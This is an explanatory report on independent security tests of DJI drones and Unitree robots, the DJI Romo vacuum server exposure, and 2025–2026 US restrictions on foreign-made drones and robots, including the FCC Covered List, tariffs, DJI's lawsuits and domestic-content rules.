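DJI has put its drones through outside tests since 2018, when its lawyers hired the American firm Kivu. According to sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a critical review of these tests, Kivu bought four consumer models itself, tested them only in the United States, and concluded that users could control which data the drones collected and sent. Kivu found that the drones uploaded photos and flight logs only if the user chose to. It also found some vulnerabilities, which DJI fixed before Kivu finished its report, and noted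 that DJI had accidentally left data on its Amazon servers open to the public.

The US Interior Department, which uses drones to monitor wildfires and wildlife, worked with DJI from 2017 on a "Government Edition" that never connected to the internet. According to the National Law Review, department staff loaded the software onto each drone and copied off the flight data by hand. The Interior Department (2021) tested the drones for 15 months and 2,245 flights, then allowed them only on non-sensitive missions whose data it could publish. sUAS News reports that the department wanted a special edition because a partner had found a data leak in an ordinary DJI drone. The department's approval is therefore weak evidence about the security of the drones that other customers buy.

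In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested DJI's government-edition drones and found one connecting to DJI's commercial servers and downloading the ordinary firmware. DJI fixed this with software updates during the test.

Researchers DJI had not hired found more. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) reports that River Loop and two other security firms, Synacktiv and GRIMM, examined DJI's phone apps a year earlier and reached similar results. One component logged a good deal of information about users' phones, and DJI appears to have removed it after the firms published their findings.

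Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), an academic team in Germany, found the most serious flaws. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* showed that an attacker could gain deep control of two DJI models and their remote control, and that some flaws might let an attacker crash a drone mid-flight from a distance. DJI had fixed all 16 flaws before the team published, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2023). The team also decoded the identification signal that DJI drones broadcast and found it unencrypted. CASA, the Bochum research cluster where some of them worked, explains that practically anyone could use the signal to locate both the drone and its pilot, which is dangerous for a pilot in a war zone.

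OnDefend's test, from October 2025 to March 2026, was the most thorough. It covered two current models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, with their controllers and apps. DJI paid for the work, as DroneXL reports, but OnDefend bought the consumer drones in shops without telling DJI and took the business models from dealers' stock. The testers recorded network traffic before, during and after flights, scanned for hidden radio signals and compared the circuit boards with the expected parts. They found no hidden access routes and no data going to addresses outside the United States. They rated ten problems as low risk and none higher.

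sUAS News objects that DJI presents such tests as proof of something much larger than they measured. Each covered particular models running particular software for a few months, and in several of them DJI repaired the worst problems before the public saw the results. OnDefend itself warns that its findings do not extend to future versions. But sUAS News does not think the tests point to spying either, and it notes that none of the documents shows DJI stealing data.

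The American addresses show only where data went first. Some of the connections in OnDefend's test reached US servers associated with the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, and recording a drone's traffic cannot show whether anyone later copies data from an American server to a Chinese one. A test of two drones also cannot rule out an update that DJI sends to one chosen customer. The tests are good evidence against the constant flow of pictures from ordinary drones to China that many buyers fear, but much weaker evidence about what DJI could do if it wanted to or had to.

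The US Defense Department says it has more evidence, and in April 2026 it drew on classified and unclassified intelligence to oppose DJI's request to come off the Covered List (DroneLife, 2026). DroneXL argues that if the classified evidence includes hidden access routes, either that evidence or OnDefend's published findings must be wrong. That follows only if both concern the same models and software. The classified evidence could equally be about DJI's servers or its ties to the Chinese state, which OnDefend did not test. DJI (2026) replies that nobody identified a specific flaw when the FCC listed it in December 2025. The FCC has invited public comment on OnDefend's audit (*Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology*, 2026).

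### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The clearest case of a hidden access route is in the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree sold widely to consumers and universities. Two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that a program called CloudSail started whenever the robot was switched on. It opened a tunnel, a private connection through which someone elsewhere could reach the robot even behind a firewall. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the disclosure by AHA!, the security group that handled the case, explains that Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, could take complete control of the robot and reach other devices on the owner's network. The documentation did not mention CloudSail, and owners were not asked to accept or refuse it.

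According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found a public web page could also see where Go1 robots were and watch live video from those online, without logging in. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* reports that Go1s with the service turned up on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. AHA! provisionally scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10, or medium severity, partly because an attacker needed a key, though press reports called it critical.

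The researchers did not claim to know whether Unitree meant to leave CloudSail in place, ZME Science notes. Somebody had to install it and set it to start automatically, so it was not a coding slip. But CloudSail is a commercial product for managing equipment remotely, and it ran openly under its own name, which would be odd for a spying tool. It may have been a support tool that Unitree forgot to remove or to mention. The researchers' first warning, sent over Twitter in December 2023, seems to have had no effect. After they published in March 2025, Unitree cancelled the key within two days and, by AHA!'s account, made no announcement. Unitree could issue a new key, so AHA! advised owners to remove the service themselves.

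The flaw known as UniPwn, which the same two researchers published in September 2025, looks more like carelessness, since it gives Unitree no power it did not already have through updates. It affects the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. Owners use Bluetooth to give a new robot their Wi-Fi details, and Unitree had protected this step with the same encryption key in every robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot. A captured robot could also infect others nearby, so one attacker might capture a whole group. The researchers told Unitree about the flaw before they published.

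The same paper contains the most detailed published test of what a humanoid sends to outside servers. On 9 September 2025 the researchers recorded ten minutes of a G1's traffic to two servers, which they describe as Chinese infrastructure. The robot connected within seconds of starting up. Every five minutes it reported its battery state, its orientation, the force and temperature in every joint, and a list of the programs it was running. A separate conversation service stayed connected to a third server.

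*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer account of the same work, says in its summary that the robot also sent audio and visual data. The evidence does not support this. The shorter paper says the team could not confirm it, and the amounts recorded are far too small for video. The two servers received 187,378 and 27,301 bytes, about 215 kilobytes in total. Ten minutes of high-definition video takes up roughly a hundred megabytes, several hundred times as much. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the first server, which would be about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, so either the rate or the byte count is wrong.

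Still, the G1 contains software that can stream video to the cloud, and the test lasted only ten minutes. It is unknown whether Unitree ever collects pictures or sound from customers' G1s. The test does show that Unitree receives regular reports on how each connected robot is working, without asking the owner. These reports can reveal when a robot is busy and how hard it is working, which a factory might prefer to keep private.

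### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

The largest exposure of household robots came from a server error. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and obtained the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries.

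Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal had access to their live cameras, microphones and maps. He could produce floor plans of strangers' homes, and the servers exposed internet addresses that suggested where those homes were, according to DroneDJ. Azdoufal did not misuse the access and told the technology site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

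DJI designed the Romo vacuum with privacy in mind. DroneXL noted when the Romo went on sale in Europe that it stored room maps on the machine rather than on DJI's servers. But its live connection passed through those servers, and this exposed what the cameras saw.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the problem itself in late January, that two researchers then reported it through DJI's reward scheme for finding flaws, and that DJI has fixed it completely. DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The Verge disputed part of this account because the access still worked after DJI had said the problem was fixed. Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, dates the final fix to 11 February. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at the time that DJI still had other security flaws to fix.

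The Romo case shows how much a maker's servers can reach even when the maker intends no harm. Nobody involved needed a hidden access route or a government order, and anyone who controlled those servers, lawfully or not, could have seen the same things.

### Poor security, or a Chinese problem?

US agencies have warned for years that Chinese drones could help Beijing spy on Americans. The US Army stopped using DJI drones in 2017 over cyber vulnerabilities, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have since warned operators of power grids and other infrastructure. The determination behind the July 2026 import rule extends the argument to robots and warns that attackers could "remotely commandeer" them, as quoted by the FCC (2026). *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the determination's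 evidence includes an intruder's access to up to 7,000 household robots. That number matches the Romo case, so the intruder was probably Azdoufal. Paganini's *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (2026) points out that the regulator cited no confirmed attack campaign against robots in use.

Many security researchers see poor security as a more general problem. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the Romo story by calling connected household devices as a whole "horribly insecure". Mayoral-Vilches writes that robots often go on sale without basic protection, and that researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020. He gave the G1 a B, and he and his co-authors called its security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

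That praise deserves some caution. The paper's comparison lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, although the paper's main finding is a key that Unitree built into every robot. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security software he recommends. Comparable tests of American humanoids are hard to find, probably because few outsiders own one. Robots from other countries could plausibly have flaws as bad as Unitree's, but nobody has shown that they do.

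The two views are partly about different risks. A robot made anywhere can have a careless flaw, and every case here in which someone got access to strangers' robots involved a flaw or an undisclosed support tool, with no sign of a government behind it. The risk of a government order depends on which country has power over the maker. If that is the main fear, the case against Chinese robots would stand even if their security were perfect, because the maker could use a secure update system to carry out the order. How likely such an order is remains in dispute, and there is very little published evidence about it.

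### What each remedy can stop

| Remedy | Careless flaw | Hidden access route | Government order to the maker | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline mode | Closes flaws reached over the internet | Works if the whole device is offline | Works while offline | Leaves nearby attacks |
| Independent audit | Finds many | May find one in the version tested | No effect | Helps by finding flaws |
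| Owner-controlled updates | Can delay repairs | Stops one arriving in an update | Stops a harmful update | Stops a tampered update |
| Separate network | Limits the damage | Limits how far it reaches | Little effect if the robot is still online | Protects other computers |
| Security standards | Catch common mistakes | Little effect | No effect | Make attacks harder |
| Ban by origin | No effect if replacements have similar flaws | Keeps out new models from that country | Keeps out new models from that country | Little effect |

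Offline modes block the most manufacturer access, provided that they really cut the connection. OnDefend found that DJI's Local Data Mode kept the flight app from sending users' data, and that the app did not send data from those flights after testers turned the mode off. But the controller's operating system and its other apps could still connect to the internet, so OnDefend advised operators to switch off the controller's network connection as well. A robot with no internet connection is still vulnerable to a Bluetooth attack like UniPwn.

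Going offline limits humanoids more than drones. A pilot can fly a drone without the internet, but a robot that relies on a distant AI model for speech or planning may lose much of its usefulness. Mayoral-Vilches recommends full isolation only for sensitive sites, and accepts that isolation rules out many uses. Elsewhere he suggests putting robots on a separate network from office computers and blocking their traffic to the telemetry servers. Owners have to block this traffic on their own network equipment, because the G1 restarts its telemetry programs if someone shuts them down.

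Controlling software updates is a customer's best defence against a manufacturer that turns hostile, or is forced to. The Interior Department did this by loading DJI's software itself and testing each new version before accepting it. Few customers could do the same, since the department needed more than a year of testing to approve two models. Software fixes also have to wait for approval, which leaves known flaws open for longer.

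Regular audits would make controlled updates more practical. OnDefend recommends a full test of every new firmware version and software tests every one to three months. If a maker or regulator paid for these tests and published the results, smaller customers could install only the versions that had passed. But an auditor who examined only the robot would have missed the Romo flaw, which was in the servers. An audit of what a maker can see has to include the maker's servers, which requires the maker's cooperation.

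Security standards have the same gap. By the time DJI published its reply, the Romo held certificates under a European standard for consumer devices and the standard linked to the EU's radio-equipment rules, as well as a top-level rating from the American testing company UL. These probably made the vacuum itself safer, but they did not prevent one customer's token from giving access to 7,000 other people's machines.

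A ban by origin is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at government orders, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding a flaw. It does nothing about careless mistakes in the robots that replace the banned ones. It also works slowly, because the US rule applies only to new models and leaves existing ones on sale and in use. Paganini reports that makers are allowed to keep updating the software on those robots until at least January 2029. This exception lets them repair flaws in thousands of robots, but it also leaves Chinese makers able to change the software in every robot they have already sold in the US.

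## What happened when the United States restricted foreign drones?

The United States restricted foreign-made drones seven months before it restricted foreign-made robots. Since December 22, 2025, nobody has been able to bring a new model of foreign-made drone to the American market without an exemption. Older models are still legal to buy and fly. Police forces complain of higher costs. American drone makers have raised billions of dollars, though they would have raised some of it anyway. There is no reliable count of whether Americans fly fewer Chinese drones than they did a year ago.

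### From the armed forces to the whole market

The first restrictions applied only to the government's own drones. The Army stopped flying DJI products in 2017, and the Pentagon suspended purchases of all off-the-shelf drones in 2018. The Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones in January 2020, except for emergencies such as wildfires. Section 848 of the 2020 defence act barred the armed forces from buying Chinese drones.

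Troops still needed small drones, so the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started a programme called Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems, the official term for drones). The programme checks drones against security criteria and lists those that pass. Civilian agencies can also buy from the list. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* traces the programme to section 848.

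In December 2023 Congress passed the American Security Drone Act, which barred all federal agencies from buying drones made by Chinese companies. From December 22, 2025, the act also barred agencies from flying these drones and anyone from paying for them with federal grants. The grant rule affects police and fire departments, which often use grant money to buy equipment. The FCC listed foreign drones on the same day the rule took effect, so any change since then in what police forces buy has at least two possible causes.

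Section 1709 of the 2025 defence act targeted DJI and its smaller Chinese rival Autel. It gave the national security agencies until December 23, 2025 to review DJI, and the company would join the Covered List automatically if none of them finished (DroneXL, 2025). DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) reports that DJI asked five agencies for a review and none began one.

Two days before the deadline, a group of government agencies judged all foreign-made drones an unacceptable risk, and the FCC listed them the next day. The law firm Wiley wrote in *In Unexpected, First-Of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that the industry had widely expected action on DJI and Autel, but few people had anticipated a ban on drones from every foreign country.

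| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Section 848 | Pentagon purchases of Chinese drones |
| January 2020 | Interior Department order | Non-emergency flights by the department's own drones |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal purchases, then federal use and grant money from December 2025 |
| December 2024 | Section 1709 | New DJI and Autel products, unless a security agency cleared them within a year |
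| December 22, 2025 | Covered List entry | New models of all foreign-made drones and their critical parts |
| July 2026 | Two FCC proposals | Import and sale of some models already approved |
| August 13, 2026 | Tariffs | Adds 10% to 100% to the import price |

### How a Covered List entry works

Under a 2019 law, the FCC relies on four outside sources, such as a national security agency or a group of agencies with the right expertise, to judge whether a product is dangerous. If one of them judges that it is, the FCC must add the product to its Covered List. Almost every device that sends radio signals needs FCC approval before anyone can sell it, and the FCC may not approve listed equipment. Drones use radio to receive commands and send back video, so once they are listed, companies cannot sell new models in the United States.

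The FCC has to list whatever the agencies name, so it does not weigh the cost to buyers at that stage. The public had no chance to comment on the drone decision before it took effect. Wiley describes the body behind the decision as unnamed.

Until then the list had named 12 companies, all with ties to China or Russia. Drones were its first entry for a whole type of product, covering drones of every size and critical parts, including flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. A company from an allied country could probably avoid it by making its drones in the United States, but DJI and Autel cannot, because Section 1709 covers their equipment wherever they build it. It also covers any American firm that makes their equipment under licence.

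The government has since added four exceptions, including two that the FCC made in January 2026. One covers drones on the Blue UAS list. The other covers drones that count as domestic end products, which must be made in the United States with American parts worth more than 65% of the total cost of components, according to the law firm Steptoe. Both exemptions were due to end on January 1, 2027, but the FCC (2026) has extended them by a year. Toy drones became exempt in June.

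The fourth exception, Conditional Approval, covers individual products that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security has cleared. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) lists the first four, including a Verge drone and the Scout 137 from ScoutDI. The government has not published the applications, but its guidance indicates that a plan to move production to the United States is critical to winning approval. The approvals were originally due to expire at the end of 2026, but Commercial UAV News reports that the FCC has removed the expiry date.

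Drones approved before the listing kept their approval, but manufacturers could no longer change them, even in small ways that normally need no permission. This would have blocked repairs to faulty software. A month later the FCC waived the rule for updates that fix security flaws or keep a drone working, so DJI can still send these to drones Americans already own.

### The FCC turns to approved models

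When the FCC (2025) listed foreign drones, it promised not to disrupt the use of drones it had already approved. In January 2026, however, it revoked some sales approvals that DJI and Autel had received shortly before the listing, without announcing which products this affected. DJI (2026) also told a court that the FCC had used the listing to "severely restrict" imports of its existing products. DJI is a party to the lawsuit, but if its account is right, older models have been harder to get than the rules suggest.

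In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to stop imports and sales of equipment it had already approved, while letting owners keep using it. It first used this power on June 26, 2026, against older products from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the same power could apply to every older DJI drone.

Three weeks later the FCC (2026) proposed to use it against nine drone and camera businesses. The agency suspected eight of selling copies of DJI products under other names, and none had answered its questions. The ninth, XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones, had asked for more time to find out whether China's export controls allowed it to answer. The FCC replied that a foreign government's rules were no excuse.

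A second proposal, on July 21, was far broader. The FCC (2026) wants to end imports and non-government sales of approved foreign drones that it regards as "military-grade". A drone would qualify if it met any one of seven tests:

- It weighs 55 pounds (25 kg) or more at take-off.
- It can spray pesticides.
- It has a thermal camera.
- It has lidar, a laser sensor used for mapping.
- It is a docking station, which recharges drones between flights.
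- Its maker designed it specially to carry military equipment.
- It can fly in a coordinated swarm, including for light shows.

Many of these features are ordinary in civilian work. Thermal cameras help rescuers find missing people at night, and Timm, who has used drones professionally for almost ten years, calls these cameras one of the most effective tools that police and search teams have (*The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, 2026). The FCC argues that the same camera lets a soldier find a hidden person. The camera can do both, and the disagreement is about whether a useful sensor becomes more dangerous to the United States when a foreign company has made the drone.

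The proposal would give sellers 180 days to stop. In June, the FCC allowed only ten days for older Huawei and Hikvision products, because a longer warning might encourage importers to rush in more stock. The FCC cites the number of products involved to justify the longer period for drones, but importers would have the same incentive to stockpile. If the FCC adopts the rule, DJI's American sales could well rise before they fall.

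Comments on the proposal closed on September 2, according to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026). TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reports that 98.6% of respondents opposed it and that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse it. Skydio's reluctance is more informative, because people who write to a regulator are rarely typical of the public. On December 1, Timm still described the ban as a proposal.

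Rules based on origin also give sellers a reason to disguise it. Besides the suspected DJI copies, the FCC (2026) has begun a case accusing a company called Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming that its product was American-made.

### The tariffs of August 2026

On August 13, 2026, President Trump signed tariffs on imported drones under section 232, a law that allows duties on national security grounds. Wiley's *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts* (2026) lists a 100% tariff on drones that weigh more than 25 kg or have thermal cameras, and on their docking stations and some parts. The tariff on smaller drones without sensitive features is 25%. Both rates took effect on September 3, but the 25% tariff on parts for smaller drones starts on February 9, 2027.

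Importers pay a 15% tariff on drones from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and 10% on British drones. To get these rates, they must certify that substantially all the hardware, software and technology comes from those places or the United States. A Japanese drone with a Chinese flight controller might not qualify.

The lower rates help allied manufacturers much more with thermal drones than with ordinary small camera drones. A Chinese thermal drone with an import price of $5,000 costs $10,000 after duty. A German one, taxed at 15%, would cost the same with an import price of about $8,700, which is 74% higher. For the camera drones, the advantage is only 9%. DJI's lead over Western consumer drones has usually been larger than that, and DJI could absorb some of the duty.

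The tariffs matter mostly for older drones, because the Covered List already keeps out new foreign models that have no exemption. If the FCC also bans sales of approved thermal drones, the 100% duty on Chinese thermal drones will hardly matter outside government purchases.

American manufacturers pay too, because they import parts. In High Plains Journal's *Blanket foreign drone ban takes industry by surprise*, Arthur Erickson, who runs the Texas farm-drone maker Hylio, said that foreign cameras, motors and batteries were critical to making drones in the United States. His objection deserves some weight because he stands to gain from a ban on Chinese farm drones, which removes his strongest competitors. Under the tariff order, companies that promise to build or expand an American factory, with construction starting before January 20, 2029, can import some drones and parts free of these duties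 while they build. The amount depends on the factory's planned output.

### DJI's two court cases

DJI is fighting two separate designations, and winning one case would not settle the other. The older case concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has included DJI since October 2022. On August 14, 2026, an appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) reports that the judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that a judge will examine the classified evidence for the first time, and that DJI stays on the list in the meantime. DroneLife adds that the decision does not affect the Covered List, so it does not allow DJI to sell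 new drones.

The second case does concern the Covered List. On February 20, 2026, DJI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, to overturn its listing. DJI (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped legally required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees fair process before the government takes away liberty or property.

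The FCC (2026) replied that the case was premature because one of its bureaus had made the listing, and by law a company must appeal to the commissioners before it can go to court. As Wiley notes, the commissioners have no deadline for hearing such an appeal, so they could leave the ban in force for years without court review. DJI (2026) answered that the listing was already final because it immediately stopped the company from selling new products. Autel chose to appeal to the commissioners. No ruling on the FCC's objection had been reported by early December 2026.

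### What replacing Chinese drones costs

The clearest government price comparison comes from an internal Interior Department memo that the *Financial Times* reported on in 2021. The memo estimated that the first Blue UAS drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as those the department already had and would meet only about a fifth of its needs. The military had chosen these drones to scout for soldiers, while the department wanted to map land and monitor wildlife, which explains some of the price gap. The Blue UAS list is much longer now and the ratio is probably lower, but there is no newer comparable official figure.

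In spring 2023 Florida banned public agencies from flying drones from "foreign countries of concern", including Chinese drones they already owned. DroneXL (2023) reported that the sheriff's office in Putnam County, a small rural county, had about $150,000 invested in drones and related equipment. Officer.com's *Compromised Air Space* reports that lawmakers set aside $25 million for replacements but refused to let agencies use their old drones until they wore out.

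That sum would replace the drones of about 167 agencies like Putnam's if the new ones cost the same as the old, or about 55 if they cost three times as much. Florida has 67 county sheriffs and several hundred city police departments, though many have no drones. Most of this cost came from the decision to ground working drones, which the federal listing did not do. A police department that can fly its DJI drones until they fail will spread the cost of replacing them over several years.

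Other states have restricted police drones. Arkansas passed a law the same year, and DroneXL (2024) counted at least four states with restrictions by April 2024. It reported that sheriffs in North Carolina accepted the security concerns but could not afford American replacements.

Days after the federal listing, police groups warned that it could ground thousands of drones (Einhorn and Versprille, 2025, *Police concerned about ban on Chinese-made drones*). The listing did not ground them, because owners could keep flying. The groups' complaint that American drones cost more and have worse cameras has held up better. In October 2026, police forces with tight budgets were still facing higher costs (Diaz, 2026, *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*).

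Police1 reports that in a survey by DRONERESPONDERS, an organisation for police and fire drone crews, a large majority of respondents said they would prefer American drones if price and performance were comparable. This suggests that most crews are not attached to DJI as a brand. It also implies that they do not think American drones are comparable yet, though the answers do not show how much more they would pay.

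The costs come as public agencies want more drones. Bloomberg Government's *NY Police Drone Use Expands With Tech Tied to Chinese Firm* (2025) reports that New York's state and local agencies had at least 876 drones registered in 2024, up 65% in two years. If prices rise, some departments will buy fewer drones than they planned, and counts of grounded drones will not include that effect.

Farmers face the greatest uncertainty, because federal policy towards them is inconsistent. The tariff order spares certain parts for heavy farm drones, while the FCC's July proposal would classify any drone that can spray a crop as military-grade, on the grounds that someone could use it to spread a chemical or biological weapon. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) repeats DJI's claim that it contributed $515 million to American agriculture in 2023.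 DJI has a strong incentive to make that figure large, and the article does not explain how the company calculated it.

### Has American production grown?

The FCC argues that its listing has already led to billions of dollars of investment and thousands of manufacturing jobs. DroneXL (2026) reports the agency's investment total as more than $4 billion since December 2025. The FCC's examples include $600 million for the delivery company Zipline, over $110 million for the military drone maker PDW and Skydio's promise to spend $3.5 billion on American manufacturing.

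Some of these examples have little to do with the listing. Zipline announced its funding on January 21, 2026, a month after the FCC acted, and investors usually take longer than that to negotiate a deal that large. The FCC also cites a new plant where Anduril, an American weapons company, makes combat drones, but Anduril had announced its Ohio factory in January 2025. Several of the other companies sell mainly to armed forces, which already could not buy Chinese drones.

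Military spending would have drawn investors to the industry anyway. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1.4 billion to expand production of small drones, and the Pentagon has since begun a programme of about $1 billion to buy cheap attack drones in very large numbers. Skydio's promised spending is the most likely to have resulted from the trade rules, because Skydio competes with DJI for police customers. But Skydio also sells to the Army, and it has not yet spent most of the money.

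Comparing investment before and after December 2025 could also understate the effect. Congress passed section 1709 a year earlier, so investors had good reason to expect that DJI would lose access to the market, and some may have acted on that expectation in 2025.

The FCC's notice gives no figures for how many drones American factories produced before or after the listing. Investment normally comes a year or more before output, and some of the new factories have not opened. The duty on small-drone parts has not taken effect. It could help or hurt American manufacturers, since it will raise their costs but give local parts makers a reason to expand.

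### DJI's share of American skies

Estimates made before the listing put DJI at about 80% of the American market in 2018 and over 90% of consumer drones in the United States in 2025. In August 2026 Xinhua put DJI's share of the *commercial* market at over half, citing only "statistics". These figures cover different kinds of drone, so they do not show that DJI's share collapsed.

DJI's share of drones in use would fall slowly even if the rules worked well. Suppose DJI made 80% of the drones now flying and owners replaced a fifth of their drones each year. If its share of new purchases immediately fell from 80% to 40%, it would still account for 72% of drones in use a year later. Since shops can still sell DJI's older models, the real decline in the first year was probably smaller.

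## How does the 2026 US rule on foreign-made robots work?

Since July 28, 2026, companies have needed Pentagon clearance to sell new models of foreign-made mobile robots in the United States. The government imposed this rule by adding robots to the FCC's Covered List, as it had done with drones. The robot and drone entries differ most in how they define a foreign product. Whether a robot counts as foreign depends on where it is built and how much its foreign parts cost, not on whether the company is American or Chinese.

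### Which robots the rule covers

The agencies that asked for the listing said that a loss of foreign supply could disrupt the economy and national security, and that attackers could use a robot's network connection to spy on Americans or take control of the machine. The FCC then listed "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices".

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists the criteria a foreign-made robot must meet to be covered. It must move over the ground, work at a distance from its human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software that controls it. Ordinary Wi-Fi is hundreds of times faster, so the speed threshold excludes very few connected robots, but a robot with no data connection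 would fall outside the rule. The software, which includes the weights of AI models, can run on the robot or on a distant server.

The rule exempts road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices, mostly because other rules apply to them. It also exempts fixed industrial robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* concludes that the rule probably covers the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses but not arms bolted to the floor. An arm would probably lose its exemption if a company mounted it on a connected, self-driving cart.

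The rule also covers most robot vacuums and lawn mowers, because they exceed the weight limit. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* raised the possibility that the government had included vacuums by accident. Sidley's view that the inclusion was deliberate is more convincing, because the government's evidence included a case that matches the Romo vacuum flaw.

The FCC listing does not affect sales to the federal government, so a government laboratory could buy a new Chinese humanoid robot that a private university could not. By contrast, restrictions on drones applied first to the armed forces and last to private buyers.

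### What makes a robot foreign?

The government took its definition from the Buy American rules for federal purchasing. A robot is foreign unless it is a "domestic end product", which, as with drones, means that it is made in the US and that American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% for products delivered from 2029. The calculation leaves out the cost of development and final assembly.

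If a company assembles a robot in Ohio from $30,000 of parts, $12,000 of them foreign, the robot fails because American parts make up only 60% of the total cost. To pass with the same total, the company has to cut the cost of its foreign parts to below $10,500, and to below $7,500 from 2029.

| Version of the robot | Foreign parts | American parts | American share | 65% test | 75% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
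| Original design | $12,000 | $18,000 | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| $1,600 of foreign parts replaced at the same price | $10,400 | $19,600 | 65.3% | Passes | Fails |
| $4,600 of foreign parts replaced at the same price | $7,400 | $22,600 | 75.3% | Passes | Passes |
| Same foreign parts, more expensive American ones | $12,000 | $22,500 | 65.2% | Passes | Fails |

The last version passes with the same foreign parts. The test compares costs, so a company that pays more for its American parts gets a higher score, even though it depends on foreign suppliers as much as before.

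For the same reason, a robot can pass when all its magnets are Chinese. Magnets are a small part of a robot's cost. Even $1,000 of them, a generous estimate for this robot, would use less than a tenth of the $10,500 allowance. If the company buys motors from an American factory, the magnets do not count, because the Buy American rules apply to the origin of parts that go directly into the product, not to the origin of what those parts contain. China could still halt production of the robot by withholding the magnets, so the rule does little about the most serious chokepoint.

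Actuators matter much more because they usually make up at least 40% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. A humanoid with entirely foreign actuators would usually fail, even if every other part were American. It could pass if an American factory built the actuators, even from Japanese reducers and Chinese magnets. The rule therefore gives robot makers a strong reason to buy American actuators, but gives the actuator factory no reason to look for American magnets.

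Tom's Hardware points out that the Buy American rules waive the cost calculation for commercial off-the-shelf products, which only have to be manufactured in the United States. If that waiver applies here, a company could assemble robots in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts and still pass. But off-the-shelf products are ones that companies already sell in substantial quantities, and a new model waiting for the FCC's authorisation usually has no sales. Sidley advises companies to do the calculation and keep a record of it, because they have to certify to the FCC that their robot is not on the list.

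Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* explains that the rule may cover robots that an American firm makes abroad but not those that a foreign-owned firm makes in the United States. Section 1709 names the drone makers DJI and Autel, but no law names the Chinese robot makers Unitree or AgiBot, so either could in principle build a plant in Ohio and sell robots that the rule doesn't cover.

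Those robots could run software written in China and send telemetry to servers there, because the test does not consider who designed a robot or controls its updates. A Japanese humanoid with excellent security would fail the test. The rule is therefore poorly suited to preventing spying and hijacking, one of the government's two reasons for it. It better addresses the fear of losing foreign supply, although it does not cover the magnets.

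### Permission from the Pentagon

A robot that fails the test can still reach the market with a Conditional Approval. Only the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, can grant one for a robot, whereas the Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for drones. Robots have no equivalent of the Blue UAS list of approved drones.

Applicants have to disclose who owns them, their full list of parts and suppliers, and where they designed the robot and wrote its software. They also have to present a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment. A company officer certifies the application, and the company then reports its progress against the plan every quarter. The department's decisions are final, and if a company breaks its commitments, the department can cancel its approval and bar it from ever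 applying again.

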